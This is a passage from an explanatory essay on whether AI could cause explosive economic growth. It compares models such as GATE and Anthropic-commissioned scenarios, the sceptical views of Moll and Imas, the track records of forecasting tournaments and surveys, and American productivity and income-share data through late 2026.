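Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list two further reasons to expect a large acceleration. An AI workforce could expand very quickly, and rapid automation would raise output by a large amount in a short period. They examine nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. This doesn't show that explosive growth is likely. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's forecast of 18 points on Cunningham's list assumes full automation within 20 years. In that scenario, wages eventually fall by about 85 percent.

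The forecast of 30 points comes from GATE, a model in which investment in computing power produces AI that automates a growing share of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth in GATE can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires automating about 50 to 70 percent of them. This seems to conflict with Jones and Tonetti, who find that infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by less than 20 percent in total. The speed of the gains probably explains part of the difference. A 50 percent gain in output adds about 1.4 percent a year if it takes 30 years, and 22 percent a year if it takes two.

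GATE predicts fast growth because its planner invests very heavily in AI. The planner chooses the spending that is best for a typical household over its lifetime, which for AI in 2025 meant investing about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. Nobody invested on that scale. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he doesn't personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. He expects growth of that kind to take longer, and he allows for errors in the model.

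Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about advanced AI, has argued in interviews that the physical inputs can multiply too. AI would at first direct human workers and existing factories to build robots. The robots would then build more factories, power stations and chip plants, which would produce more robots. Labour and capital could both double many times before the supply of sunlight and minerals limited them. This answers the objection that AI can only think, provided that AI and robots do every step. If people still had to do 3 percent of the work, Jones and Tonetti's bottom row would apply. The early doublings could also be slow, even if later ones were not, because they would have to use today's mines, ports and planning permits.

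### Whether the economy can absorb it

People at AI companies often predict growth of this order. Moll and Imas (2026) collect several examples in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year, which is at most half the threshold for explosive growth. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that annual growth could reach 30 percent or more in the coming decade.

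Ben Moll and Alex Imas are economists who accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth needs all of these assumptions to hold:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
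3. Someone can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

These conditions are not equally necessary, so requiring all of them can make the forecast look too improbable. The economy could absorb some cyber damage and still grow quickly. The fifth condition looks too strong, because *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reaches 15 percent growth with almost no contribution from faster research in the wider economy. The second condition restates Baumol's argument, and the forecast depends most on the first.

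Moll and Imas also ask readers to think about levels of income before growth rates. Over 15 years, growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles income, and 16.6 percent multiplies it by ten. The exercise is useful, but it relies on a sense of plausibility that comes from living in a rich country. China grew at close to 10 percent a year for about three decades after 1978. Growth was easier because China was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere, but its experience shows that a large economy can build and reorganize at that pace. Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 14 percent and their main claim was wrong.

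*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also addresses the first condition. They distinguish progress in AI methods from product development and adoption, and argue that adoption happens only as fast as people and organizations change. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

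Unlike an electric motor, AI could help to redesign the workplace. An AI that can do a whole remote job could use the same software and instructions as the person it replaces, and people could build new companies around it without waiting for old ones to change. This would make the comparison with electricity much weaker, but the figures for 2026 show little sign of it. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect about 14 percent of the economy's tasks by the middle of the year, and that workers and firms used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

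### One model with three answers

Korinek and colleagues wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company whose chief executive made the 10 to 15 percent prediction. They present three scenarios for the American economy without assigning them probabilities. All three use the same equations but different assumptions about AI progress, AI adoption and how much AI disrupts the labour market.

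| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

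Growth without AI would be 2 percent, so AI adds either less than half a point or more than 13 points in the same model. The model's TFP gain is roughly Acemoglu's product of four numbers: labour's share of income, the share of tasks affected, the share of that work done with AI, and the resulting gain (in logarithms). The modest inputs give 0.7 percent, the same as his ten-year figure, and the extreme ones give 14 percent. GDP rises more than TFP because machines replace workers and investment rises in response. The model also includes weak links, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, but they don't prevent rapid growth over a few years if AI takes over enough tasks quickly enough.

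Growth of 15 percent could not last long in this model. In the extreme scenario, AI already does 30 percent of all work by 2030, and it can do at most the 62 percent that is cognitive. After that, growth would have to come from robots or faster research. The model stops at 2030 mainly because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics. It also omits some of the feedback between research and automation, and includes self-improving AI only through an assumption about the size of the productivity gains. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says that self-improving AI would probably drive the extreme scenario, so choosing between the scenarios requires judging whether AI research speeds itself up.

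Forecasting output also requires forecasting adoption. If AI has the extreme scenario's capabilities but is used at the modest scenario's rate, the approximate gain in total factor productivity falls from 14 percent to about 5 percent. With modest capabilities and the extreme rate of use, the gain is about 2 percent.

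## How forecasts from each side have scored

No takeoff has happened yet, so nobody can score a forecast of one. But both sides have also made shorter-term predictions, and many of those about AI capabilities can now be checked.

The largest early record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts. Superforecasters are people who ranked near the top of earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on geopolitics. They are only a stand-in for economists. Like an economist taking the outside view, they tend to start from how often similar things have happened, but few work from growth theory.

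By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
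| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, but the experts were less surprised. That may be because they knew more about AI, or because experts tend to expect fast change in their own field. The climate results point to the second explanation. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were also further off on the price of green hydrogen, again because they were too optimistic. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

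Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which such rules tend to predict well. A takeoff would be a break in the trend, so the rules' success is weak evidence against one.

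Accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Another tournament question was whether world output would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. Experts thought this more likely than superforecasters did, and months of debate did not close the gap. The short-run scores are no reason to prefer either group's answer.

### Newer scores on capabilities

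People who expect fast AI progress have forecast recent benchmark results more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

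| Measure | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
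| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the respondents were more bullish about AI than nearly anyone. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI estimates that correcting it would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, so the survey doesn't show that the shortest timelines are right.

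The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Their forecasts have often been too cautious. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The set had only about 15 problems, so a few lucky solutions could have raised the score considerably.

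A second miss is harder to attribute to luck. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among experts who answered both times, 53 percent now think AI will most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, by 2040, up from 38 percent nine months earlier.

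AI has been slower to master practical tasks. In January 2026 a forecaster at Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about AI risk, made ten predictions for the year and scored them in August. By then AI had solved the hardest problem at the year's Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. But it was unclear whether an AI could organize a child's birthday party from start to finish, which the forecaster had given an 80 percent chance, and no AI was close to organizing a wedding. Overall, AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead.

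*AI 2027* made the opposite error. The forecasters' own review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. That figure gives each category of prediction equal weight, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute; weighting the individual predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The speed-up that AI gave to AI research was behind, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated it at the start. This second miss matters more for a takeoff forecast, because the predicted jump to superintelligence depends on that speed-up becoming very large.

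In April 2026, an outside tally, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), counted 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, and 4 as behind. Most of the others were still emerging or too early to test. All of these scores cover the part of the scenario before AI takes over its own development, so they don't test the predicted takeoff itself.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate has produced a similarly mixed score. In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn reviewed their side remarks in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?* Yudkowsky was right to dismiss Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson thought promising. He was also right that AI would come before brain emulations. Hanson expected a capable AI to need a vast store of knowledge, while Yudkowsky put more weight on a clever design. Hanson was closer on this point, since today's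 language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. These predictions were about how people would build AI, so they don't settle whether one system could suddenly pull ahead of the rest.

In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers more directly about that feedback. They asked how likely it was that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Each time, about half of those who answered gave it at least an even chance. These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because they came before AI agents did much research, but they show that researchers who knew how to build AI still disagreed about the feedback.

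### What economists and AI experts expect for growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions about the American economy to 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone first gave a forecast that allowed for all their uncertainty about AI, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth.

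| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The groups also agreed closely about AI itself. Economists gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030, and AI experts 62 percent. The AI experts in this sample held less extreme views than the industry's best-known figures, and even for the rapid scenario they forecast growth far below explosive levels.

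The economists' growth forecast for that scenario is hard to defend. In the scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, at no more than the current human cost and with at least the same reliability, and robots can work in any factory. The median economist thinks the economy would be growing at 3.5 percent a year 15 to 20 years later. Even Moll and Imas's sceptical baseline is higher, at 4 to 5 percent. Slow adoption could explain a low figure in 2030, but it is less likely to explain one in the late 2040s, when firms would have had 15 to 20 years to adopt the technology. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

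The forecasts are also very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the economists' typical 80 percent range for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1 to 7 percent, and the AI experts' from 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports similar answers from LEAP's experts in mid-2026. Their median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 under rapid progress was 5 percent, with a one in ten chance of at least 10 percent.

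### Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

Karger and colleagues used the survey to ask why economists' forecasts differ. They pooled all the economists' probabilities for growth up to 2030 into one distribution and divided its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

| Source of spread in the growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
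| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

Most of the spread therefore comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Economists' disagreements with each other are almost entirely about how AI will affect the economy.

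Cunningham had compared published forecasts and reached the opposite conclusion, which Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Both findings can be true, because the two studies compare different forecasts. The published ones range from Acemoglu's estimate to models of full automation, so assumptions about AI would naturally explain much of the gap. Many of them also work out what would happen under assumptions that the forecaster may not think likely. Karger and colleagues analyzed the personal beliefs of a single group, most of whom expect AI to have modest effects.

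Those modest effects largely explain why the last figure in the table is so small. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If rapid AI adds about one percentage point to growth, as they believe, that 13-point gap changes the growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If they believed that rapid AI would bring 30 percent growth, the same gap would change it by almost 4 points. Disagreement about AI can therefore look unimportant because the whole group expects AI to have little effect on growth.

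The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as one category, so it counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. This error is probably small, since the economists' median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 points. A bigger worry is that respondents may have interpreted "rapid" differently. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, though the written explanations suggested to them that most respondents had read the scenarios similarly.

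LEAP respondents in February 2026 gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than the economists and experts in the earlier survey had, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. Persuading economists that AI will improve quickly may therefore not change their growth forecasts much, unless it also changes their minds about adoption and bottlenecks.

### The growth figures so far

American output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. That is well above the five-year average of roughly 2.5 percent that all the groups expect, but one quarter is weak evidence. Growth also passed 4 percent in the third quarter of 2023, when spending on AI was much smaller. Some of the 2026 growth came from building data centres, which adds to output whether or not the AI they run later makes anyone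 more productive.

Productivity is a better test of that, and it has not surged. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. This is about the average rate since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus reasoned that if computers and software could replace other inputs easily enough for growth to keep accelerating, we should first see productivity growth speed up, capital earn a rising share of income, and information technology make up a rising share of capital. The two shares were rising in the American data, but slowly, and productivity growth was not speeding up. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

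The newest figures change this picture only a little. Productivity growth still isn't accelerating, but workers' share of income has kept falling. The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter. The year is on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929. That fits Nordhaus's test for capital's share, but workers' share began falling long before modern AI, and economists have also blamed trade and the growing power of large firms.

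AI could not have had much effect on these statistics yet. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 1.4 percent of work involved AI in mid-2026. If that work became 35 percent more productive, as in their modest scenario, total productivity would rise by at most about half a percent over several years, far too little to notice among ordinary fluctuations. The figures show that an economic takeoff has not begun, but not whether one will follow once AI does a large share of the work. They are even weaker evidence about the kind of capability takeoff Yudkowsky predicted, in which growth stays ordinary until the end.

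Clearer results will come over the next few years, but some won't help to choose between the two sides. Moll and Imas's bet, which runs to 2033, tests only the most extreme forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check the survey's forecasts against what happens (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). Since economists, AI experts and superforecasters all have a median forecast of 2.5 percent growth up to 2030, that result will do little to separate them as groups. It will be more useful for finding individuals who expected something different and were right.
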